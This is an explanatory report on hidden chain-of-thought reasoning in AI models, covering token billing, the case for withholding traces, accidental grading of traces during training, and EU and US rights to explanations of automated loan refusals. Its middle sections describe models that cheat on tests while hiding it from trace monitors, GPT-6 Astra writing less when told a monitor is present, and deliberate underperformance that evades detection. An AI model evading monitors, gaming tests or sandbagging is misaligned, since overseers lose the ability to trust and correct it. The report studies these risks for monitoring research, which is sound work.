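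### Paying for reasoning that customers can't count

OpenAI and Anthropic charge for every reasoning token the model generates, at the output-token price. Anthropic's customers pay the same whether they receive a summary or an empty field. Because the bill doesn't match the amount of text they can see, they have to trust Anthropic's token count.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls it "token inflation" when a provider increases the hidden token count to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. The simplest way is to report more tokens than the model produced. A provider could also pad the reasoning with repeated or irrelevant text, which would be unfair to charge for even though the count was accurate.

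*CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted third party verify the hidden tokens for the customer. But the provider controls both the trace and the bill. *Token Inflation* (2026) showed that a dishonest provider could get past CoIn by reusing or inventing plausible blocks of reasoning, and inflate the token count by 1,469% on average. A customer whose model had written 1,000 reasoning tokens would pay for about 15,700. Another proposed audit, for cases where customers can read the full reasoning, checks for statistical signs of overcharging. A provider could still inflate the total by 50.85% by overstating some counts and understating others.

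These papers demonstrate that customers would struggle to detect inflated token counts, but not that any company inflates them. The hidden traces that Panfilov and colleagues recovered from Claude models had about as many tokens as Anthropic had billed, which is some evidence against the simplest form of inflation, where a company just adds to the count.

Padding would be harder to rule out, because an auditor would have to decide which parts of the reasoning were worth paying for. Du and colleagues found that few steps clearly change where a model is heading, but some of the others may still be necessary, so even an auditor with the full trace could find it difficult to tell them from padding.

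## The argument for withholding the raw reasoning

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, explains why users can't see its raw traces. The company hoped to use the trace to "read the mind" of the model, for example to check whether it was manipulating a user. For that to work, the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI couldn't train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. It also didn't want users to see a trace that hadn't had this training. The argument has four premises:

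1. A trace is informative only if developers don't train it to look good.
2. If users could see the trace, developers would have to train it to look good.
3. Such training makes the trace less informative.
4. Hiding the trace from users removes the need for such training.

A trace can "look good" because it is easy to read or because it contains nothing embarrassing. Rewarding the loan model for clear English is very different from penalising it for mentioning postcodes. The argument for withholding works only if making traces visible leads developers to use the kind of training that does the damage.

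### Leaving the trace alone

OpenAI later gave two reasons to expect an ungraded reasoning trace to be candid and useful. Reinforcement learning teaches the model that it won't be punished for "thought crimes" in the trace, and also favours traces that lead to high-scoring answers.

Neither reason ensures that a trace contains what a monitor needs. Training neither penalizes nor rewards the loan model for writing "postcode" in an ungraded trace. In the 2024 announcement, it is only an assumption that the trace is faithful and legible.

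*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examined reinforcement learning that rewards only answers a program can check. Monitorability sometimes rose early in training although nothing rewarded it, but the gain depended strongly on the training data, especially its diversity and whether it included instruction-following tasks. Training with longer contexts could reduce the gain even when it improved performance. The more monitorable models often attended less to the reasoning trace when producing the answer, so a trace can become easier to monitor without the answer depending on it more. Leaving a trace ungraded therefore doesn't guarantee that it is informative.

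### Developers who show their traces

Several developers of open-weight models return raw traces to their customers, so a developer can evidently run a business without hiding them. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* reviews what these developers have published about their training. Nearly all of them first train the model on curated reasoning traces, include incentives for readability, and train on people's preferences after the reasoning stage. One developer filtered the output of an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to obtain "reader-friendly" reasoning for this purpose.

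Developers who show traces do shape them, but visibility may not be the reason. Readable traces may also be better material for starting a new model's training. OpenAI influenced o1's hidden traces too. In the same announcement, it reports teaching o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them in context, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that it couldn't train policy compliance into the trace. Perhaps OpenAI taught the model to consider the rules without rewarding traces that appeared to obey them, but that would still have influenced what the model wrote.

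A developer worried about embarrassing traces can also filter them before users see them, without changing the model. If applicants complained about postcodes, a filter could delete the word from their copies. Those copies would be misleading, but the engineers would still have the original as evidence. So it is too strong to say that developers "would have to train" visible traces. Korbak and colleagues' warning that visible traces would give developers legal and reputational reasons to train them is easier to defend.

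### What penalties do to a trace

OpenAI's own 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, by Baker and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that such training does harm. They found that strong penalties for bad thoughts could remove any mention of cheating from a model's trace without stopping the cheating. They suggested that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some improvement in the model to keep its traces useful.

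To see why this can happen, suppose a coding task gives 1 point for passing the tests. An honest attempt passes one time in ten, while cheating always passes. A monitor deducts half a point if the trace mentions cheating. Honest work averages 0.1 points, open cheating 0.5 and silent cheating 1. Raising the deduction to 2 points makes open cheating the worst option, but silent cheating is still the best. No penalty based only on the trace can make honest work score higher than silent cheating.

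Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, explain why some experiments find this effect and others don't. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the output $y$ and a part that depends on the text of the trace $z$:

$$R = R_{\text{output}}(y) + R_{\text{CoT}}(z)$$

The effect on monitorability depends on how the two parts relate. The loan examples here are invented.

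| Relation | Meaning | Loan example | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Text that scores well can't describe the computation that earns the output reward | The output reward favours using postcodes, and the trace loses points for mentioning them | Monitorability falls |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and still describes that computation | The trace has to be in capital letters | No change |
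| Aligned | Writing text that scores well leads the model to better computations | The trace earns points for correct repayment arithmetic | Monitorability improves |

Researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards on two tasks, planting a backdoor in code and tracking coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. In the coin task, a length penalty counted as a conflict because it forced the model to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, which may be why models in some earlier studies never learned to hide their reasoning.

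The scheme assumes that the trace is transparent at first and that the important computation happens in it. The second assumption is doubtful for something as simple as a preference for certain postcodes. A developer also has to know which computations the output reward favours. If the loan model learned from old decisions and nobody realised that those decisions depended on postcodes, the penalty for mentioning postcodes would look harmless.

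The readability incentives that open-weight developers use seem mostly orthogonal, so they may do little damage. Penalties for embarrassing content are more dangerous. The case for hiding traces therefore depends on whether showing them would lead developers to penalize such content, and there is much less evidence about that than about the effects of the penalties.

### Training a trace to reveal more

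Developers can also train traces to be more informative, as Bakker and Anwar did with their reward for mutual information. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ traces $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each followed by an output. The reward for trace $z_i$ depends on how much more likely its output $y_i$ is after that trace than after the average trace for the same prompt:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\ln p(y_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, z_k)\right],$$

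where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the output. Suppose the loan model writes four traces for one file, and the one-token output "refuse" has a probability of 0.9 after two of them and 0.3 after the others. The average is 0.6, so a trace from the first pair that ends in a refusal earns $\ln(0.9/0.6) \approx 0.41$.

To stop the model from inventing a private code, the method penalises it for changing which outputs follow a given trace. The method also concentrates on the least informative traces. One experiment started with a small coding model that the researchers had trained to cheat on tests while evading a monitor.

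| Training applied to the evasive model | Cheats the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for informative traces, with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for informative traces, without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Rewarding the model for longer traces raised detection only to 3.9%, so length explains little of the improvement. The method also worked on gpt-oss-120b after training compressed its traces. On graduate-level science questions, it restored 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it restored only 23.6% of the lost monitorability.

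These results are good evidence against the claim that all training on a trace harms it. But the monitor still missed most of the cheating, and the method has a gap that matters for the loan applicant. If her postcode settles the decision, the model refuses with the same probability after any trace, so every trace earns a reward of zero, whether or not it mentions the postcode.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, address this more directly by training models to describe how a cue in the prompt affected them. They tried three methods:

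- fine-tuning a model on responses it had written with extra guidance to describe the cue's role
- reinforcement learning with rewards from language models that judged the traces and answers
- letting a copy of the model with extra guidance correct the responses that the model was writing during training.

All three generally improved monitorability. The reinforcement learning version uses a judge to reward the trace, which OpenAI tries to avoid, but the reward is meant to encourage disclosure.

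Fu and colleagues also show that such improvements are hard to measure. In the postcode experiment, the model refused in 80% of runs with the original postcode and 30% with a different one. At least $R = (0.8 - 0.3)/0.8 = 62.5\%$ of the refusals with the original postcode therefore happened because of it. If a monitor flags a share $T$ of those refusals as influenced by the postcode, the share $r$ that it catches among the refusals the postcode caused lies within

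$$\max\left(0, \frac{T + R - 1}{R}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1, \frac{T}{R}\right).$$

With $T = 50\%$, $r$ could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The usual score is based on the upper limit. In one test, training raised the upper-limit score by 12.45 points but lowered the lower-limit score by 6.22, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the monitor got better at catching what the cue caused.

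The results weaken the idea that a trace is useful only if developers don't train it. They don't favour showing traces to users, because a developer could train hidden traces in any of these ways.

### Graders that could read hidden traces

The last premise is that hiding a trace removes the need to train it. A developer can still train on hidden traces by accident, as OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had done. In some of its reinforcement learning, language models called graders score transcripts, and those scores feed into the reward. Some graders for recent models had received the traces as well. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem when it built a system to detect such grading automatically and ran it on past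 training.

OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Seeing the trace made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on the score.

Redwood mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. But it described how both checks could miss real damage. If the model's trace revealed a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, that would be 15 in every million trajectories overall (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). If the grader penalized only those, the model might learn to leave the goal out of its trace without changing anything else, and the monitorability score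 would stay the same. Redwood considers it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training suppressed signs of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying.

Small proportions can still add up to a lot of training. Redwood supposes that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of it was affected and the trace swayed the grader in 1% of those cases, the pressure would cover

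$$10^{13} \times 0.015 \times 0.01 = 1.5 \times 10^{9}$$

tokens. OpenAI did run experiments with heavier pressure, and all but one affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. They found no substantial change in the properties they measured, such as how confident the trace sounded. Rare admissions of bad intent could respond differently.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three:

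- A technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's traces to the reward function, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
- An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training.
- Traces from Opus 4 were exposed too, apparently because Anthropic had no clear priority about avoiding it.

The larger error would have been easy to find. If 8% of grader inputs contain traces, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. The same sample would almost certainly have missed the smaller error. Redwood suggests changing only the trace and checking whether the reward changes, a test that a program could run on many more transcripts.

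In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. OpenAI made its own disclosure later. If specialists couldn't tell, a bank or a loan applicant has no way of knowing whether anyone graded the trace behind a decision.

### Pressure that spreads from the answer

Grading a model's answers may affect its traces even if no grader sees them, because habits the model learns for its answers can carry over to its traces. Researchers call this spillover. For example, if a grader penalises every loan refusal letter that mentions a postcode, the model may stop mentioning postcodes in its traces too.

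Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put considerably less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's models do, largely because of Anthropic's training. In his account, the accidents aren't the main cause. Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its thinking and its output, and sometimes thinks in the output, where training judges it. His guess is informed, but his post doesn't measure the difference.

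Traces can also inherit problems from earlier models. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of older ones, so a model may imitate a predecessor's evasive style even if nobody graded its own traces. Hiding traces from users does not prevent inheritance or spillover. Redwood Research thinks these could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warns critics against focusing only on direct grading.

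### Models' growing control over their traces

A model that can control what it writes in its trace could mislead a monitor even if no penalty had taught it to. OpenAI measures this control with a suite of more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that 13 models followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, which it considered good news for monitoring.

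Six months later, GPT-6 Astra followed the constraint much more often than earlier models. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI published, Astra did so on 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own tests gave lower figures. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Control is harder to maintain over a long trace, so differences in length may explain part of the gap between the two sets of tests.

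In one example, OpenAI asked the models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything except the question. Sol wrote that it wasn't allowed to analyse the question, then named a candidate. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer.

OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's traces, and quite confident that the architecture isn't responsible for the increase in control. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, doubts the company's related claim that Astra's loss of monitorability has little to do with recurrent depth, but *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* gives no separate evidence for his doubt. Forkast, a trade publication, presents the link between recurrent depth and less legible traces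 as fact.

OpenAI also found that control over the chain of thought rose during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and that the increase was correlated with the ability to answer without a chain of thought. The correlation makes sense for the question about the masked man, because a model that can recall the answer immediately can fill its trace with anything. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Astra could also control the form of reasoning that it was apparently using. When OpenAI told it to alternate capital and small letters, it wrote out a full physics derivation in that style.

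OpenAI also tested whether Astra would deceive a monitor, which goes further than following an instruction about style. It told Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor that read only the traces caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a message saying that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to evade it. Some successful attacks came with no trace. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught every successful attack.

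In another test, OpenAI told the models to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their traces caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors and nearly 100% of Sol's.

Hiding traces from users doesn't stop a model from trying to evade the developer's own monitor, which still has access to them.

### Copying, harmful content and confused readers

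OpenAI's 2024 announcement also lists user experience and competitive advantage among the factors behind its decision. On the day of the launch, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other developers from training their models on its traces.

This worry about distillation is reasonable. A trace shows a method in detail, where an answer gives only the result, and open-weight developers evidently value traces enough to collect and filter them for training. Even traces with wrong answers can be useful, since *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* found that training on them reduced accuracy only slightly. Hiding traces is an imperfect defence, since Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden traces from two commercial models. It also affects customers who need only a few traces. A competitor needs them in bulk, whereas a bank investigating a refusal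 might need 30 for the same file. A developer could instead limit the number of traces a customer receives, or forbid training on them by contract.

Harmful content gives a developer a stronger reason to withhold some traces from everyone. A model might work out how to carry out an attack before it decides to refuse. OpenAI rates Astra's cybersecurity ability as Critical, the first model it has rated that high. Traces can also contain private information. The loan model might quote a note about the applicant's former husband, who has the same address on file and never agreed to disclose his debts to her.

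These are reasons to remove particular passages. OpenAI applies the same logic when it advises developers using gpt-oss to show users a summary with harmful content blocked, although a summary removes far more than the harmful parts. Because filters make mistakes, a developer might reasonably withhold whole traces on subjects such as weapons, but that risk hardly justifies withholding a trace about repayments.

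The risk of confusing readers is the weakest of these reasons. Raw traces can be very hard to read, and *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* mentions that GPT-5 sometimes produced gibberish in its traces. An applicant could easily mistake a guess the model discarded for the bank's real reason. But summaries can mislead people too, and a reader who finds a raw trace baffling at least has a reason to be careful with it. Developers could also show the summary by default and let users open the trace with one click.

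### Whether commercial motives dominate

Critics suspect that developers cite safety as a cover for protecting a valuable product. A policy of hiding traces doesn't show whether the critics are right, because a developer could adopt it out of either concern for monitoring or fear of competitors. Cases where these two motives would lead to different policies are more informative.

The four-premise argument is about pressure from users, so it doesn't justify withholding traces from safety evaluators who work in confidence. Yet Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, according to OpenAI. It could read Astra's traces for two of its three days of testing. The need to keep traces candid doesn't explain these limits, though security or lack of time might.

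The safety argument explains Anthropic's behaviour less well than OpenAI's. Anthropic also stopped showing full traces, but Redwood Research notes that the company relies little on monitorable traces in its risk report and that preserving them wasn't a top priority. Anthropic used to send customers who needed full reasoning to its sales team, which makes sense if the main worry is copying, since a contract can restrict what a customer does with the text.

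According to Redwood Research, the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account of the accidental grading was the scale of its reinforcement learning, which the company left out because it is commercially sensitive. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the pressure from the grading was too weak to matter.

Other evidence makes it less likely that OpenAI's argument is only a pretext. The company monitors the traces whenever Astra works with tools, including for customers, and says this takes significant compute. It also disclosed the accidental grading and Astra's decline in monitorability, though both weaken its case. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, Mowshowitz calls the company's statements on the subject excellent, although he thinks it understates the decline.

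Soon after o1's release, Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024) reported that users who asked the model about its reasoning risked losing access to ChatGPT. A company would want to stop people from extracting traces if it feared copying, but also if it believed public traces would create pressure to clean them up, so the threat of bans could support either explanation.

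Developers probably withhold raw reasoning both for safety and for fear of copying. The safety argument is a good reason not to penalise what a trace contains, and OpenAI has acted on it despite some drawbacks. It is a much weaker reason to refuse a bank the trace of a single loan decision, and the fear of copying seems to explain that refusal better.

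## What users and people affected by a decision are owed

A developer may refuse to give a bank the trace of one loan decision for fear of copying, but the bank or the applicant might still have a claim to it, depending on what each needs to find out.

The loan officer wants to check an answer. If the trace reads "Repayments would be 640, about a third of income", she can divide 640 by 1,900 and look up the bank's limit. It hardly matters to her whether the model really did this division, because she can verify the argument herself.

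The bank is accountable for every letter it sends, so it needs to know what generally influences the model's decisions and to keep records that let it reproduce a decision later. An auditor might want to know whether the model refuses more people from one district than their finances justify, and could judge that far better from thousands of decisions than from any single trace.

Only the applicant depends on the reasons for one particular decision. She has to choose whether to correct a figure, apply for a smaller loan, complain or give up, and her only information is a letter about lending criteria.

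### The argument for showing people the trace

The case for disclosure has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who makes an important decision about a person owes that person the real reasons.
2. The trace is the best record of those reasons.
3. The person should therefore see the trace.

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) describes hiding the chain of thought as a decision about whether the people who depend on AI systems can interpret those systems. It recommends full traces for businesses that use AI in critical applications, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and decision processes that regulators can audit. These recommendations don't cover the refused applicant, so she would benefit only if the bank or a regulator acted for her.

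The first premise seems right, because the applicant can't contest a reason she doesn't know. But it doesn't support a right to read everything the model wrote. Many courts publish their judgments and keep their deliberations secret, and few people think this wrongs the losing side. A judgment contains the reasons the court stands behind, and a higher court can overturn it if they are bad. Similarly, the bank owes the applicant a statement of the factors that decided her case, and it must answer for that statement. A raw trace may contain guesses that the model later dropped, and nobody at the bank has vouched for any of it.

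The comparison with a court works only if the bank knows which factors decided the outcome. If it doesn't, a tidy statement of reasons may be worse than the raw trace, because the bank would be presenting a guess as its reasons.

The second premise is weaker, since a trace can cite income as the reason when the postcode decided the case. Suppose the postcode decides 10% of refusals, the trace cites it in a quarter of those cases, and 1% of the traces for the other refusals cite it wrongly. Of 1,000 refusals, 34 traces then cite the postcode, 25 of them correctly. An applicant with such a trace has about a 74% chance of being right if she complains about her postcode. Among the 966 refusals whose traces don't cite the postcode, it decided 75, or 7.8%. An applicant with one of these traces gets almost no reassurance, because the probability that her postcode decided the case has fallen only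 from 10% to 7.8%.

So the trace can be valuable evidence against the bank but is poor evidence in its favour. This is a reason to let someone look for the 34 traces. It doesn't show that the other 966 applicants would be better off reading theirs, and 75 of them would get a false reason for the decision if they did.

A developer such as OpenAI can't use this weakness to dismiss traces as worthless, because it relies on them for its own monitoring. It can consistently reply that traces can help to catch misbehaviour across many cases and still be wrong about one applicant. But a developer who gives that reply can't also produce the trace in court to show that income decided the case. If the bank or the developer does cite a trace in its own defence, the applicant should be able to read and test it.

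### Whether seeing the reasoning improves judgement

Disclosure might still be worthwhile if reading the reasoning helped people judge AI decisions better, but the experiments so far are discouraging. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, when people knew something relevant that the AI didn't, they agreed with it more often if they saw its reasoning. Similarly, a loan officer who knows that an applicant has just had a pay rise might give that fact less weight after reading the AI's fluent paragraph about her income.

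Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found something similar for an earlier kind of explanation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people worked with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. Algaba and colleagues found more mixed results, since the reasoning did help some readers.

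These experiments tested people who were using or judging an AI system's answers. An applicant has a different task, which is to decide whether to complain, and trust is a bad measure of how well she does it. A better one would be

$$D = \Pr[\text{complains} \mid \text{wrongly refused}] - \Pr[\text{complains} \mid \text{rightly refused}].$$

If the bank's vague letter leads 10% of both groups to complain, $D$ is 0. If a trace that mentions the postcode raises complaints among wrongly refused applicants to 30% and leaves the other group at 10%, $D$ rises to 20 percentage points, which is the intended effect of the disclosure. If the traces mention income instead, complaints might fall to 5% in both groups. The bank might then conclude that its customers were happier with their explanations, although $D$ would still be 0.

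### What EU data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to reasons whether or not a trace exists. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in a dispute closely resembling the loan example.

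A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that cost €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this didn't let her understand how the company had reached the score. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing more.

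CK challenged that decision, and the court noticed that the company's explanation didn't fit the facts. She had been told that her credit standing was very good, but the actual profiling had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation was unfaithful in the same sense that a trace can be, and CK could tell only because it so clearly contradicted the result. A false reason for a bad score would have been much harder to detect.

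An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she scored on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert thought the company should also list the scores it produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice required something shorter, holding that CK has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The complexity of the processing doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. CK must be able to understand which of her data Dun & Bradstreet used. The company must also explain how the real profiling reached its result and why that result differed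 from the one the company had given her.

The word "actually" in effect requires faithfulness, and requiring a concise, intelligible form is close to requiring legibility. The judgment doesn't mention language models, but it would be hard to satisfy by simply sending people whatever a model wrote.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, and Dun & Bradstreet did so here. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out this blanket exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A developer could therefore not defeat a request simply by calling its traces confidential. The note about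 the applicant's former husband would go through the same procedure.

The right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, so it may not cover the loan, because the bank employs a loan officer who can overrule the model. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If the officer signs nearly everything the model recommends, the bank would have trouble arguing that she made the decisions.

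Applicants may also be able to obtain the trace itself. According to the judgment, CK can use her right of access to obtain the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet produced about her. A trace that evaluates an applicant's finances resembles such a profile, so the applicant could plausibly ask for a copy, subject to the same balancing of interests. A bank that rents its model might then have to admit that it stores an encrypted assessment of the applicant that it can't read.

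### The AI Act's right and its start date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. According to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, people can ask the deployer, meaning the organisation using the AI system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

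This right covers decisions that a person makes with a model's help, so it would still apply if a loan officer were involved. However, according to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, its practical impact is likely to be limited because it applies only to high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR right.

It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed much of the Act. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended timetable. The Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and the list of postponed parts doesn't include Article 86, which the European Commission's *Article 86* places in Chapter IX, under remedies. But the Chapter III rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027.

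An applicant could argue that Annex III already lists credit assessment and that her right under Article 86 has not been postponed. The bank could reply that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so the right does not yet cover any of them. The bank's reading looks somewhat stronger, because Article 86 requires a system to be both "high-risk" and "listed". The Commission's guidelines on classification might help, but they are late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission published a draft in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to publish the final version. For now, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

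### US rules on refused credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It isn't specific enough to say that she didn't meet the lender's internal standards or that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

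The official commentary on Regulation B is close to the European judgment on the point that matters most for traces. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. This holds even if the applicant wouldn't see what a factor has to do with creditworthiness, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

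The American rules require less in other respects. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is also unlikely to help. An applicant may therefore learn which factor hurt her without learning what she would have to change.

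### The loan letter under these rules

The bank's letter told the applicant that her application did not meet its lending criteria. This explanation does not meet the legal requirements in either jurisdiction. It is almost exactly the kind of statement that Regulation B rejects, and it doesn't tell a European applicant which of her data the bank used.

The bank might instead send her the raw trace, which gives low income as the reason. The trace is short and easy to understand, so the European objection to describing every step does not apply. Whether sending it is lawful depends on what the decision was actually based on.

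| What the bank sends | If income decided | If the postcode decided |
|---|---|---|
| The original letter | Too vague | Too vague |
| The raw trace | Probably specific enough in the US and close to enough in the EU | False, so not enough in either |
| "Main reason: the area you live in" | False, so not enough in either | Probably specific enough in the US, while an EU applicant could ask how the bank used it |

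The bank can't tell from the trace alone whether the trace is true, so sending it doesn't fulfil the bank's duty. The bank would still have to run the postcode test, and with the result it could write a better letter without the trace. A truthful letter about the postcode might expose the bank to a discrimination claim. This gives the bank a motive not to run the test, which is a reason for regulators to require it.

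For a more complicated application, the trace's form would also make it a poor explanation. If the model had worked through two years of bank statements, the trace might run to many pages, and the applicant would have to find the line that decided the outcome herself. Du and colleagues found that even language models trained to find such lines do it badly.

The bank must explain its decision even if the developer hides the trace. It can't refuse on the grounds that it rents the model and doesn't know how it works, because complexity is no excuse under the European judgment. Banks therefore have a reason to demand better access from developers or to choose models they can test.

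### Explanations that someone has tested

The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested a different kind of explanation for profiling such as CK's. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The wording in the Court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is equally cautious, describing this as something that "could in particular be appropriate".

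Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. An example is "With an income of 2,600 a month, we would have granted the loan". To find one, the bank looks for the smallest change to the application $x$ that would probably have produced an approval:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[\text{refusal} \mid x'] \le 0.1$$

Here $d$ measures the size of a change. The bank has to decide what counts as small, for example whether an extra 300 a month is a bigger change than borrowing 2,000 less. The limit of 0.1 is needed because the model's decisions vary between runs. If the real refusal rate were 10%, the bank would see 30 approvals in a row only about 4% of the time ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$), so that result is fair evidence that the rate is lower.

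The bank should test the sentence instead of taking it from the trace. In the engineer's experiment, the model still refused the file most of the time at 2,600, so a letter promising approval at that figure would have been wrong. The table adds further invented results to the experiment.

| Monthly income | Refusals in 30 runs, her postcode | Refusals in 30 runs, postcode in another district |
|---|---|---|
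| 1,900 | 24 | 9 |
| 2,200 | 23 | 0 |
| 2,600 | 21 | 0 |
| 3,400 | 0 | 0 |

A tested counterfactual can be true and still hide the reason an applicant would most want to contest. The bank could now truthfully write, "We would have granted the loan if your income had been 3,400 a month." The applicant would conclude that she earns too little. She wouldn't learn that, because of her address, she needed a higher income than the 2,200 that would have been enough in another district.

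This happens because many changes would lead to an approval and the bank chooses which one to report. An applicant who wants a loan next year needs the figure of 3,400, while one who wants to challenge the refusal needs both columns. A regulator could reduce the bank's discretion by requiring it to always test certain fields, including the postcode and close substitutes such as the branch name, and to report any that made a difference.

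The table also shows that the model approved the original file in 6 of 30 runs, which no trace would show. The applicant was therefore refused partly by chance. If the bank has to explain the procedure it actually applied, it should arguably tell her this too. A better solution would be to run borderline files several times and take the majority decision, or send them to a person.

Counterfactual explanations have practical advantages over traces. The bank can produce them for a model whose reasoning it can't read. They give competitors no reasoning to copy, and they put no pressure on the developer to clean up its traces. But counterfactual explanations can detect only the influences that somebody thought to vary. If a note reading "Branch manager expects a refusal" determined the outcome, a test that varied only 20 form fields would miss it, whereas a trace might mention it. Raw traces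 are therefore useful to the people who design the tests, even if applicants never see them.

### Access to the trace in a dispute

Showing every applicant her trace would inform the few whose trace contains something damaging, but it would mislead those whose trace is false. It would also give the developer reasons, of the kind Korbak and colleagues warn about, to train the traces. A narrower option is access in a dispute, where the developer and the bank keep the trace and an authority or court obtains it if the applicant contests the decision.

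European law already provides most of the procedures needed. The Court's procedure for trade secrets lets a judge read the material first and release all or part of it. Data protection authorities can also demand information from the company that controls the data and from any company that processes it for them. The developer of a hosted model would probably be covered, so an authority could obtain a trace that the bank has never seen. The authority's staff are legally bound to secrecy, which should ease the worry about copying.

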